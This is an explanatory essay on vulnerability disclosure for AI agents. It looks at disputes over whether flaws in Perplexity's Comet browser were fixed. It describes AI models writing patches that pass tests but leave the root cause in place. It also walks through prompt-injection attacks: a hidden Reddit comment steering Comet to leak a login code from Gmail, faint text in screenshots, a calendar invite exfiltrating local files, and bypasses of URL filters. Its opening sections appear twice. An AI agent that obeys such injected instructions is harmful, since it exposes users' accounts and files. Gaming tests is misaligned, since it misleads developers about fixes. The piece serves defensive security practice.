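# Who should decide whether a vulnerability in an AI agent has been fixed

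## What it means to say an AI agent flaw is fixed

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, for example by clicking, sending email or running commands. Like all software, agents have security flaws. Normally a researcher reports a flaw, the company that makes the agent repairs it, and the two publish an account of it. Sometimes, though, the company says the flaw is fixed and the researcher says the attack still works. Users who have given the agent access to their email and bank accounts then have to decide whether to keep it switched on.

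In 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity appeared to have patched a flaw in Comet, its browser with a built-in agent. In a note added after publication, they reported that Perplexity had not fully mitigated the attack. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

The vendor is the company that makes the affected product and issues the fix, and the finder is the person or company that discovers the vulnerability and reports it. Brave was a rival finder, meaning one that competes with the vendor or sells protection against the flaw. A rival finder gains if customers hear that a repair failed, while the vendor benefits from news that it worked. They disagree about the fix status, meaning whether a reported flaw is unfixed, mitigated, partly fixed or fixed in a given version on a given date. Such disputes have no adjudicator, a person or body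 with accepted authority to rule on them. But part of the trouble comes before any question of authority, because people use the word "fixed" to mean at least five different things.

### The attack, and the path of a report

Many of the disputed flaws involve prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. A language model receives the user's request and whatever the agent fetches to carry it out as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page where a stranger has written, in white letters on a white background, a request to open the user's mailbox. A human assistant would see that the second request came from somebody else, but language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then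 kept quiet* explains. The agent may therefore open the mailbox, which it can do because it works inside accounts where the user has already logged in.

A finder who notices such a flaw will usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the vendor first and publishing it later, on a date the two agree on or the finder announces. The embargo is the period before publication. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, outlines the steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, decides how urgent it is, and prepares a fix. The vendor and finder then publish, and whoever runs the software installs the update.

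After the vendor says a flaw is fixed, someone should retest it before publication by repeating the attack or variants of it. CERT/CC's table of roles gives the person who reported the flaw only one job during the repair: "Confirms fix". Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain gave similar advice in July 2026. Their *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA et al., 2026) tells vendors to share the fix with the finder for validation and to look for other flaws of the same class. It adds that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may discover the flaw on their own in the meantime.

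Confirming a fix is harder than it sounds. How hard depends a great deal on where the flaw is.

### Flaws in code and flaws in behavior

Some agent flaws are in ordinary code. The program fails to check something before it acts, and the repair is to add that check. Anyone who has the code can see whether the check has been added.

Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested a fix in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. PraisonAI can load extra tools from files on the local machine, but should do so only if the operator has opted in. After a report that it skipped this check, the developers added one. Garware planted a harmless file and tried to get several versions to run it. Version 4.5.139 ran it. In version 4.6.31 the reported route no longer worked, so anyone repeating the original demonstration would have called the flaw fixed. But the developers had not added the check in a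 different source file, and a second route through that file still ran the planted file. Version 4.6.32 closed the second route, which now has its own CVE record, a public catalog entry that gives a vulnerability a standard identifier.

This is a clear example of an incomplete fix, a change that stops the reported demonstration but leaves the underlying weakness exploitable. Anyone can verify this from the published packages, without relying on the vendor's word or the finder's. Garware opened them and found that the check was absent from 4.5.139, which the advisory history labels as the fixed release, and first appeared in 4.5.140.

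Even here there are ways to go wrong. A program that refuses everything, including what it should allow, will look beautifully fixed, so Garware accepted a clean result only when a permitted action at the same point still succeeded. The clean result itself went down as "no violation observed", for the tested version and configuration, and Garware is explicit that this is no proof of safety. Reading code can mislead as well. In another framework, LlamaIndex, the function that an advisory named was identical, byte for byte, before and after the supposed repair. That looks damning, but the developers could have made the change somewhere else, and Garware left the case unresolved. (The PraisonAI test also has a limit worth knowing: Garware called the loading functions directly and did not run the whole attack from outside.)

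Other flaws lie in the model's behavior rather than in a missing line of code. The model sometimes follows hidden instructions and sometimes doesn't, even when the input is the same. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, was asked to summarize texts that contained a planted instruction to call a harmless tool. The attack success rate was 50 percent with one style of wording and 4 percent with another. An attacker who sent the same prompt ten times had an estimated 93.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

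That model is far simpler than what vendors sell, and each condition had only 24 tries, so I would not apply the percentages to any commercial agent.

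## What it means to say an AI agent flaw is fixed

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, for example by clicking, sending email or running commands. Like all software, agents have security flaws. Normally a researcher reports a flaw, the company that makes the agent repairs it, and the two publish an account of what happened. Sometimes, though, the company says it has fixed the flaw and the researcher says the attack still works. People who have given the agent access to their email and bank accounts then have to decide whether to keep using it.

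In 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity appeared to have patched a flaw in Comet, its browser with a built-in agent. In a note added after publication, they said Perplexity had not fully mitigated the attack. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

The vendor is the company that makes the affected product and issues the fix, and the finder is the person or company that discovers the vulnerability and reports it. Brave was a rival finder, meaning one that competes with the vendor or sells protection against the flaw. A rival finder gains if customers hear that a repair failed, and a vendor gains if they hear that it worked. They disagree about the fix status, which is whether a reported flaw is unfixed, mitigated, partly fixed or fixed in a given version on a given date. These disputes have no adjudicator, meaning a person or body with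 accepted authority to rule on them. Part of the problem arises before the question of authority, because people use "fixed" to mean at least five different things.

### The attack, and the path of a report

Many of the disputed flaws involve prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. A language model takes in the user's request and whatever the agent fetches to carry it out as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page on which a stranger has written, in white letters on a white background, a request to open the user's mailbox. A human assistant would see that the second request came from somebody else. Language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains,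 so the agent may open the mailbox. It can do this because it works inside accounts where the user has already logged in.

A finder who notices such a flaw will usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the vendor first and publishing it later, on a date that the two agree on or that the finder announces. The period before the flaw becomes public is called the embargo. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, describes roughly these steps: the vendor checks that the report is accurate, decides how urgent it is, and prepares a fix; the vendor and finder publish; and whoever runs the software installs the update.

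After the vendor says the flaw is fixed, there should be a retest before publication that repeats the attack or variants of it. In CERT/CC's table of roles, the person who reported the flaw has only one job during the repair, listed as "Confirms fix". Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain gave similar advice in July 2026, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, from the American agency, CISA. They tell vendors to share the fix with the finder for validation and to look for other examples of the same class of flaw. They add that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may discover the flaw on their own in the meantime.

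Confirming a fix is harder than it sounds. How hard depends a great deal on where the flaw is.

### Flaws in code and flaws in behavior

Some agent flaws are in ordinary code. The program fails to check something before it acts, and the fix is to add the check. Anyone who has the code can see whether the check has been added.

Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested whether a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had been fixed. PraisonAI can load extra tools from local files, but it should do so only if the operator has opted in. After someone reported that it didn't check for this, the developers added a check. Garware planted a harmless file and tried to get several versions to run it. Version 4.5.139 ran it. In version 4.6.31 the reported route no longer worked, so anyone who repeated only the original demonstration would have concluded that the flaw was fixed. But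 a second route, through a source file where the developers had not added the check, still ran the planted file. Version 4.6.32 closed the second route. The remaining flaw now has its own CVE record, a public catalog entry that gives a vulnerability a standard identifier.

This was an incomplete fix, meaning a change that stops the reported demonstration but leaves the underlying weakness exploitable. An outsider could confirm this from the published packages, without relying on the vendor or the finder. Garware opened the packages and found that the check was absent from 4.5.139, the release that the advisory history labels as the fixed one, and present in 4.5.140.

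A program that refuses everything, including what it should allow, can pass a test without being properly fixed, so Garware accepted a clean result only when a permitted action at the same point still succeeded. Garware recorded such a result as "no violation observed" for the tested version and configuration, which is well short of proof of safety. Reading code can also mislead. In another framework, LlamaIndex, the function named in an advisory was byte-for-byte identical before and after the supposed repair, but the developers could have made the change somewhere else, so Garware left the case unresolved. The PraisonAI test was also limited, because Garware called the loading functions directly and did not run the whole attack from outside.

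Other flaws lie in the model's behavior rather than in a missing line of code. Given the same input, the model may follow hidden instructions on one try and ignore them on the next. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make an agent do what the attacker wants. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to summarize texts that contained a planted instruction to call a harmless tool. One style of wording succeeded 50 percent of the time and another only 4 percent. An attacker who sent the same prompt ten times had an estimated 93.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The model is much smaller than those vendors sell, and the percentages are rough because each condition had only 24 tries, but larger models also answer with some randomness.

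In a retest, an attack that works on 4 percent of tries has about a two-in-three chance of failing ten times in a row. A vendor who runs it ten times and a finder who runs it a hundred times can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product without either making a mistake.

### Five things "fixed" can mean

Take an invented email agent. A finder has shown that a message from a stranger can make it forward the user's invoices, and the vendor announces a fix. The announcement could rest on any of these:

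- The demonstration no longer works. *The finder sends the same message again, and no invoices leave.*
- Known variants fail. *The vendor tries sixty rewordings, some of them in Polish and some inside attachments, and no invoices leave.*
- The root cause is gone. *The vendor rebuilds the agent so that it cannot forward anything while it is reading mail from strangers.*
- The vendor accepts the remaining risk. *The vendor knows that one message in five hundred still works, and decides to live with that.*
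- The report is closed. *An employee marks the report as a duplicate of an older one, and the agent stays as it was.*

A vendor may say a flaw is fixed because the demonstration no longer works, while the finder says it isn't because the root cause is still there. Both are right by their own definitions of "fixed", and they can argue in public for weeks.

Blocking the attack that first demonstrated a flaw does little to prove that the flaw is fixed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, shows this most clearly. For each task, the testers started with an original attack text and revised it until it worked or they had made 64 attempts. The original texts succeeded on between 0.49 and 4 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. With revision, the figure rose to about 31 percent against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95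 percent against the other five. The problem would have looked nearly solved to a vendor who replayed only the original texts. Testing known variants is better, but the list is limited by the skill of the people who wrote it, and an attacker can write new variants after seeing the fix.

The root cause is the design or coding error that makes the attack possible, as distinct from one way of exploiting it. In ordinary code, the root cause can be removed, but people still miss it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two AI models write patches for six serious vulnerabilities, and the models often added guard code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Prompt injection is harder to fix. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that such attacks may never go away completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits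 prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Six months later, Ariel Fogel of the software security group OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem", as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. So a vendor who claims to have removed the root cause of a prompt injection may mean only that the agent can no longer do the damage, since the vendor can hardly mean that the model has stopped following stray instructions. That narrower claim is legitimate, and an outsider with access to the code could check it because the fix is a change in ordinary code.

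Accepting some risk is normal, since an agent that asked permission for every click would be useless. It becomes a problem when a vendor tells users that a flaw it has decided to accept is fixed. People can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, though there are exceptions, for instance when the technique is fundamentally ineffective. A vendor that responded to a flaw by adding a filter for suspicious text could therefore argue that bypassing the filter is not a new flaw. The person who found the original flaw would disagree, because an attacker can still steal the same invoices.

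A closed report is the weakest evidence that a flaw is fixed, because closing a report is an administrative step. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs (schemes in which vendors pay finders for reports), lists its labels in *Report States*. "Resolved" means that nobody should be able to reproduce the flaw any longer. But anyone who gets around the fix has to file a new report, so the old one can stay "Resolved" while the attack works again. "Informative" means that the report contains valid information but requires no action, and programs often use it to imply that they accept the risk. A report also closes as "Informative" automatically, without anyone judging the flaw, if the finder takes more than 30 days to provide further details.

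### Products that change without a version number

All of this assumes that the vendor and the finder are talking about the same product. PraisonAI 4.6.31 will be the same next year as it is today, so anyone who doubts Garware can install it and check. But if an agent is hosted on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can change the model or the server overnight, without a new version number and without the user installing anything. The finder's recording from Monday and the vendor's denial on Wednesday may then both be accurate, and a third party who arrives on Friday cannot go back and check either.

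Hosting lets a vendor repair a flaw for everyone at once, which works very well when nobody disputes the result. The security company Zenity disclosed a flaw in an OpenAI agent product on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by June 8, SecurityWeek reported. But a later change could also undo a repair unintentionally. *SkillSecurer* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It reports tests, across several models, of written patches for "skills", packages of instructions that tell an agent how to do a task. The attack worked in 13 of 30 combinations of model and skill before patching, and in 3 afterwards. In one of those three, the patch told the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's consent, but the model DeepSeek V4 Flash proceeded without doing either. The patch was worded correctly, but whether it worked depended on the model, which the vendor of a hosted agent can swap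 at any time.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, yet most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Anthropic's Claude alone comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. If a finder tests one of these and a vendor tests another, their results can differ without any real disagreement, although it will look like one to outsiders. For hosted services, the date and time of a test may be the closest thing to a version number that an outsider can record.

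### Who has a say now

The vendor writes the fix, decides when to release it and is usually the first to tell the public that it works. The finder can retest and publish the result, but cannot make the vendor accept it. A bounty platform such as HackerOne can invite the finder to retest, and the vendor's program then approves or rejects the finder's report. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is allowed to assign CVE identifiers within a defined scope, may decide that the flaw that remains after an incomplete fix is a new vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA with the first claim to decide is often the vendor itself. The press can tell users what a vendor has left out. The Next Web, for example, reported that three AI companies had paid bounties for agent flaws without issuing the public notices that would alert people on older versions. Regulators and other public authorities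 mostly deal with the process. For example, vendors in the European Union are required to have a disclosure policy, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes a program that coordinates repair and publication with the vendor.

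## Brave and Perplexity: a rival retests the fix

Perplexity launched Comet on July 9, 2025, for subscribers paying $200 a month, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Brave was building its own browsing agent and examined Comet to see how a competitor had built one. Brave reported a flaw in Comet sixteen days after the launch.

### What the demonstration did

In Chaikin and Sahib's published demonstration, a user opens a Reddit page and clicks Comet's summarize button. One of the comments contains instructions to the agent, hidden behind a spoiler tag, and Comet follows them without any further action from the user. It looks up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, starts a login with that address, opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the one-time code that Perplexity has just sent. Then it posts the address and the code as a reply on Reddit,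 and the attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

Chaikin and Sahib wrote that the same method could reach banks and company systems. That is plausible, since the agent has the same access there, but they demonstrated only the Perplexity takeover. *Building Browser Agents*, a paper from November 2025, overstates this result by including banking portals among the things that Brave's hidden instructions made Comet open.

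The attack worked because Comet sent part of the page to the language model together with the user's request, and did not distinguish one from the other. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading a user's data on another, so a malicious script on Reddit could not have read the user's Gmail. The policy did not prevent this attack because Comet opened Gmail itself, as the user would have.

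The model could treat a stranger's text as the user's, and the agent could access the user's mailbox while it was supposed to be summarizing Reddit. To address both weaknesses, Chaikin and Sahib proposed that a browser separate page text from instructions, check each action against what the user asked for, get the user's confirmation before sensitive steps, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. The programmer Simon Willison, who discussed their post on August 25, scorned the first proposal because nobody had found a convincing way to do it.

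### Brave confirms the fix, then changes its mind

Brave's timeline runs as follows:

- July 25: Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity.
- July 27: Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix.
- July 28: Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details.
- August 11: Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish.
- August 13: Brave tests again and concludes that the flaw "appears to be patched".
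- August 20: Brave publishes.
- By August 25: Brave adds a note that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and reports the problem again.

The note itself has no date, but Willison had already seen it on August 25. Brave's confirmation therefore lasted twelve days at most.

This went well at first, with Brave catching an incomplete fix within a day and telling Perplexity privately what was wrong with it. The later reversal is harder to explain, because Chaikin and Sahib attributed it only to "further testing". They may have tried new wordings after publication or repeated the old one until it worked, or Perplexity may have changed something on its servers after August 13. Brave didn't publish the wordings or the number of attempts for either test, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

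Other tests of Comet make the first two explanations believable. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* describes how the security company Guardio sent Comet to a fake Walmart page to buy an Apple Watch. Over several runs, Comet sometimes refused, sometimes stopped at the checkout and asked for a human, and sometimes paid. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before the launch. One attack text contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the auditors corrected them, Comet recognized the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who tried only the corrected version would have concluded that Comet was safe from that attack.

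Brave's timeline is some evidence that it acted in good faith when it reversed its finding about a competitor, though that doesn't make the second result right. In the August 13 entry, Brave told readers that Perplexity had apparently fixed the flaw, and it then had to correct itself in public. If it had simply wanted to make Comet look bad, it could have left that entry out.

The correction spread less widely than the original report. Thurrott's *Brave Discovers Security Vulnerability in Perplexity Comet* reported that Brave had confirmed the fix. It also credited Perplexity with a "more complete fix" on July 28, the day Brave had actually found the first fix inadequate. On August 24, a privacy forum user, shadowwwind (2025), in *Perplexity's Comet browser faced prompt injection vuln*, shared an article from The Register whose subheading still described the flaw as "now patched". The Decoder's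 *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser*, however, reported that, according to Brave, Perplexity had not fully resolved the issue. All three reports relied on Brave, so none independently established whether the fix worked.

### What Perplexity said

SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* quotes Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." Dwyer added that Perplexity had a robust bounty program and had worked directly with Brave on the fix. Perplexity also told the press that no user data had been compromised.

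On August 20, Dwyer's first sentence agreed with Brave's timeline. It does not answer the note Brave added later, because Dwyer was referring to "this vulnerability" and the note was about a kind of attack. Dwyer also did not say what Perplexity had changed, which might have shown whether the fix covered more than the Reddit comment.

The statement about user data responds to an accusation that Brave had not made. Chaikin and Sahib described what an attacker could do and reported no victims. A flaw can stay open for months without anyone exploiting it, so a lack of victims is weak evidence that a repair works. The statement is also very hard for outsiders to check, because Comet's chat and agent sessions run on Perplexity's servers, as Trail of Bits explains, and Perplexity holds records that others lack. Even in those records, an agent reading an email for an attacker may look much like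 one reading it for its user.

### What Brave stood to gain

Chaikin and Sahib were open about Brave's rivalry with Perplexity. They began their post by saying that Brave was teaching its assistant, Leo, to browse on a user's behalf, and that they had found the flaw while comparing Leo with other products. They ended it by promising to explain how Brave would secure its own agent.

They did not mention that Perplexity had reportedly tried to buy Brave that summer. On August 13, the day Brave concluded that the flaw appeared to be patched, the technology blogger John Gruber (2025) quoted a report from The Information that Perplexity had offered around $1 billion, mostly in its own stock, but that the companies could not agree on a price. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity reportedly seeking new funding on $20B valuation* (2025) also mentioned talks between the two. The $1 billion figure comes from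 one unnamed person. There is no sign that the failed deal affected Brave's tests, but a reader deciding how far to trust those tests would want to know about it.

Brave clearly benefited from publishing. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on a personal website, Sahib, the company's privacy and security chief, lists ten articles and blog posts that discussed the work and writes that it "shaped the conversation in 2025". When Brave announced its own browsing agent, it cited the vulnerabilities it had found elsewhere as a reason for releasing the agent cautiously. By May 2026 the agent was in every release channel of the browser, though users had to switch it on. Competitors' users may have benefited too, since Sahib says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser.

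None of this shows whether the retest was accurate, and readers could check little for themselves. They could watch the video and follow the steps, or subscribe to Comet and try a similar attack on their own accounts. Subscribing became cheaper on August 13, when Perplexity opened the browser to customers paying $20 a month. But they would be testing a later version of Comet than Brave had. They could not inspect the repair because Comet is not open source, and they could not repeat the tests that changed Brave's mind because Brave kept the details private. That was sensible while the attack still worked, but it meant readers had to take Brave's word for both the confirmation and its withdrawal.

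Even Brave's post is an imperfect record, because its wording has changed and nothing marks the change. In the passage Willison quoted from Chaikin and Sahib in August, page text goes to "the model". In the current post it goes to "the backend", and a new warning about the model's output follows.

Other companies also found that hidden or misleading content could steer Comet. Besides Guardio, the security firm ActiveFence reported such a flaw in October. According to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), Perplexity raised its classification of the problem after ActiveFence went public. These findings make Brave's account more credible in general, but none of them is a retest of the attack Brave reported in July.

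### One attack or a kind of attack

A vendor can fix an instance, by stopping one particular attack, or a class, by stopping every attack that works the same way, including those nobody has written yet. Dwyer's statement is easiest to defend as a claim about an instance. Brave's added note is about a class, although Brave never said how broad a class.

The audit before Comet's launch suggests that Perplexity had been through this once already. In April 2025 the auditors built five attacks, and each did the same thing: when a user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, Comet sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". In July, Brave asked Comet for a summary of a Reddit page, and the agent again went to Gmail and gave away what it found there. Polley may be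 perfectly right about the five attacks. If so, Perplexity closed five instances and shipped a product in which the class was still open. (The auditors describe the attacks in detail but give no results from a retest of their own, so the claim that the gaps were closed is Perplexity's.)

The public learned of the audit only in February 2026. That month, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, still described Comet as having "no documented third-party testing".

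Perplexity could not have stopped the whole class of attack in the broadest sense, because nobody has solved prompt injection in general. Perplexity's security team acknowledged this on October 22, as PPC Land reported, and Brave says the safeguards on its own agent do not eliminate the risk. If "the kind of attack described here" means prompt injection in general, Brave's note was true of Comet but would have been true of Brave's agent as well. Willison made much the same complaint.

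But vendors can block a narrower class of attacks, in which a page gets the agent into a user's existing accounts when the user only wanted a summary. Even if the model still falls for tricks, the browser can refuse to open other sites during a summary or keep the agent away from the user's logins. Brave chose the second approach. Its agent works in a separate browser profile with its own cookies, so an agent that obeys a hidden instruction to open Gmail will not find the user's usual account logged in. A user can still undo this protection by deliberately logging in to Gmail in the agent's profile.

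*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found research on mitigating prompt injection for Comet but no documented sandboxing or other containment, though Perplexity may have had limits that it did not describe. The most likely explanation, based on the public evidence, is that Perplexity had stopped the original demonstration by August 13 but that some related attack still worked later in the month. In that case, the fix was incomplete, though Dwyer's sentence would be true if "this vulnerability" meant only the demonstration. Neither company has published a test that would show how similar the later attack was to the first.

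### Hidden text in screenshots

That autumn, Brave found another way to attack Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask questions about it. In October, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that an attacker could hide instructions in an image by writing them in faint blue letters on a yellow background. A person would barely see the text, but Comet extracted it from the screenshot and passed it to the model with the user's question, and the agent followed the instructions.

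Brave reported this flaw on October 1, gave notice of publication the next day, and published on October 21. Perplexity made Comet free for everyone on October 2, after which far more people could run into it. This time, Brave's timeline lists no fix or retest. Willison wrote in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that it was unclear whether Perplexity had mitigated the flaw at all.

The screenshot attack is a new flaw if flaws are counted by the repairs they need. The instructions arrive by a different route, and the user has to take a screenshot first. A filter that checks a page's text would miss words that exist only in an image, so a vendor who had used such a filter to repair the July route would need a separate repair for this one. *BrowseSafe++* describes a related problem for anyone testing such defenses, which is that converting a page from one representation to another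 can remove or alter the injected text.

The root cause, however, is the same. Chaikin and Sahib pointed out that their attacks "look similar", since in each the browser fails to separate the user's words from a stranger's and then lets the model take powerful actions. They found the same flaw in other companies' products. Fellou, another browser with an agent, passed a page's text to its model as soon as the user asked it to visit the page, even if the user hadn't asked for a summary.

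The October finding is therefore poor evidence that Perplexity's August repair had failed, since Perplexity could have blocked every hidden Reddit comment and still left Comet open to faint text in an image. The finding is much more useful as evidence for Comet's users, who had to decide whether to let the agent read strangers' pages while it had access to their email.

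## SquareX, Zenity and Perplexity: one denied flaw and one fix that needed a second try

Two more companies reported flaws in Comet in the autumn of 2025. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, sent its first report on October 22, and SquareX, which sells a security extension for browsers, sent one on November 4. Both were rival finders. Perplexity spent weeks working with Zenity on a fix but told reporters that SquareX's work was fake.

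### A hidden way to run commands

SquareX's finding, which was not a prompt injection, concerned one of two extensions (small add-on programs) that come with Comet. Users can't switch these extensions off, and they don't appear in Comet's list of extensions. The one SquareX examined carries out the agent's actions. According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, SquareX discovered that it could use a little-documented interface to run commands directly on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent. The interface was part of Comet's support for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools.

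Only pages on Perplexity's own site could communicate with the extensions, so an attacker would have had to plant code on one of those pages, tamper with the user's network traffic, or break into Perplexity. For its video, SquareX instead turned on Comet's developer mode, installed a malicious extension that posed as one of the built-in ones, and used it to launch ransomware. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, said this let the researchers show, without compromising Perplexity, how someone could misuse the interface.

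The video therefore showed what an attacker could do with the interface, but not how easily an attacker could reach it. An attacker who can persuade a user to turn on developer mode and install malware has little need for a hidden interface. SquareX argued more convincingly that a break-in at Perplexity's site might have let an attacker run commands on the computer of anyone who used Comet.

### What Perplexity denied

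SquareX published its report on November 19. Jesse Dwyer, who had told the press that the flaw Brave reported was fixed, called SquareX's report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. He objected that a person, not Comet's agent, had turned on developer mode and loaded the malware. He also said that Comet does ask for consent, because users set up local MCP tools themselves, specify the command to run, and must confirm any further command.

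SquareX replied that it had never claimed the agent installed the extension. The two companies also contradicted each other on consent. SquareX's researchers said they had set up no MCP tool and that Comet had never asked their permission. The ransomware ran as soon as they reopened the browser, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. SquareX also said that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack. Their results would be the best evidence in the dispute, but neither TechRadar nor Help Net Security names the researchers or describes their tests.

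Both accounts of consent may be accurate. Comet may have asked for permission when a user added a tool in the normal way, but not when an extension called the interface directly. Garware found a similar pattern in PraisonAI, where the developers had added a check to one route and missed another. A neutral tester with a copy of Comet from before November 19 could have checked this by calling the interface and watching for a permission request.

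### What the silent update proves

SquareX's demonstration stopped working within about a day of publication and returned the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity had not announced a change, but when reporters asked, it confirmed making one out of an "abundance of caution". Its spokesperson told Help Net Security that the publicity would encourage people to try their own attacks, and that if even one succeeded, "we've still failed our users".

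The update confirms that the interface existed and that Perplexity could switch it off, but Perplexity had never denied this. Dwyer had described the interface as "simply how Comet can run MCPs locally". The dispute was over whether Comet asked for consent, and the update doesn't settle that. Perplexity might have disabled the interface because it knew SquareX was right, or because it thought SquareX was wrong but expected a wave of imitators. Similarly, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs in American courts from using a repair made after an injury to prove that a product was defective, partly because allowing such evidence might discourage companies from making repairs.

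The update also made the consent question harder to answer. Anyone who installed Comet afterwards would see the attack fail, whichever company had been right. Testing an older copy might still have settled the question, unless Perplexity had turned the interface off from its own servers.

The companies agreed on the outcome, and SquareX called the patch "excellent news from a security perspective". But Perplexity denied that there was a vulnerability and never claimed to have fixed one, so there was no claim for anyone to test. Perplexity could later bring the interface back as an ordinary feature. If it had acknowledged a flaw, users would at least recognize that the flaw had returned. Sharma said only that SquareX "would like to believe" Perplexity wouldn't reactivate the interface without telling users.

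SquareX also kept a poor record. In April 2026, its page *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* still described the interface in the present tense and did not mention that Perplexity had disabled it. The description appeared next to a pitch for SquareX's product.

### Zenity retests a block on local files

The flaw Zenity reported was a prompt injection. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack in which the attacker sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden far below the meeting details. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent follows the instructions to the attacker's website, opens files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker. Zenity says an attacker can keep revising the text until it works reliably, but gives no success rate.

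Perplexity classified the flaw as critical. On January 23, 2026, it issued a fix and asked Zenity to confirm it. The fix stopped the agent from opening addresses that point to local files, though users could still open them by hand. The block was in Comet's code, so it did not rely on the model to detect an attack.

Four days later, Zenity reported that the original attack failed but that the agent could still browse the files if the address was written slightly differently. Perplexity began work on a second patch that day and issued it on February 11. Zenity confirmed the patch on February 13, which some press accounts give as its release date, and published on March 3. Zenity had therefore caught the incomplete January fix during the embargo, before its post made the attack public.

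Only Zenity is known to have confirmed the second fix, through what it calls "internal testing". It doesn't give the version of Comet, the number of attempts or the forms of address it tried. *A calendar invite was all it took* (2026) reports that Perplexity did not respond when The Register asked for comment. Zenity's confirmation still deserves more weight than Perplexity's own would have, because Zenity sells protection against such attacks and has little to gain from declaring a vendor's repair sound. Zenity also praised the design and wrote that the agent could not reach local files "no matter the prompt or the situation".

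That was too strong, because by August 7 Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) was reporting that Zenity had bypassed the block twice. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* explains that the second time, a short addition to the end of the address got past the filter. Zenity's March timeline does not include this bypass, so Zenity probably found it after confirming the February patch. Zenity says it reported the bypass to Perplexity, but does not say when, or whether Perplexity has fixed it. In August, another Zenity page, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, still listed the flaw as "Fixed prior to public disclosure".

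A block in code is easier to test than a model's behavior, but a filter has to recognize every one of the many ways to write an address. Zenity's February retest was good evidence that Perplexity had blocked the two forms Zenity had reported. To support the broader claim, someone would have had to inspect the filter or try many other forms, and Comet's code isn't public.

### What the patches left open

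Even a perfect block on local files would not have stopped the agent from reading strangers' text and acting in the user's accounts. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often, but Zenity called this a "soft boundary" because it is less dependable than a block in code. In August, Zenity said it had steered Comet to AI tools running on the user's computer and used them to take control of the whole machine. Nine months earlier, SquareX had warned that a different route could lead to the same result.

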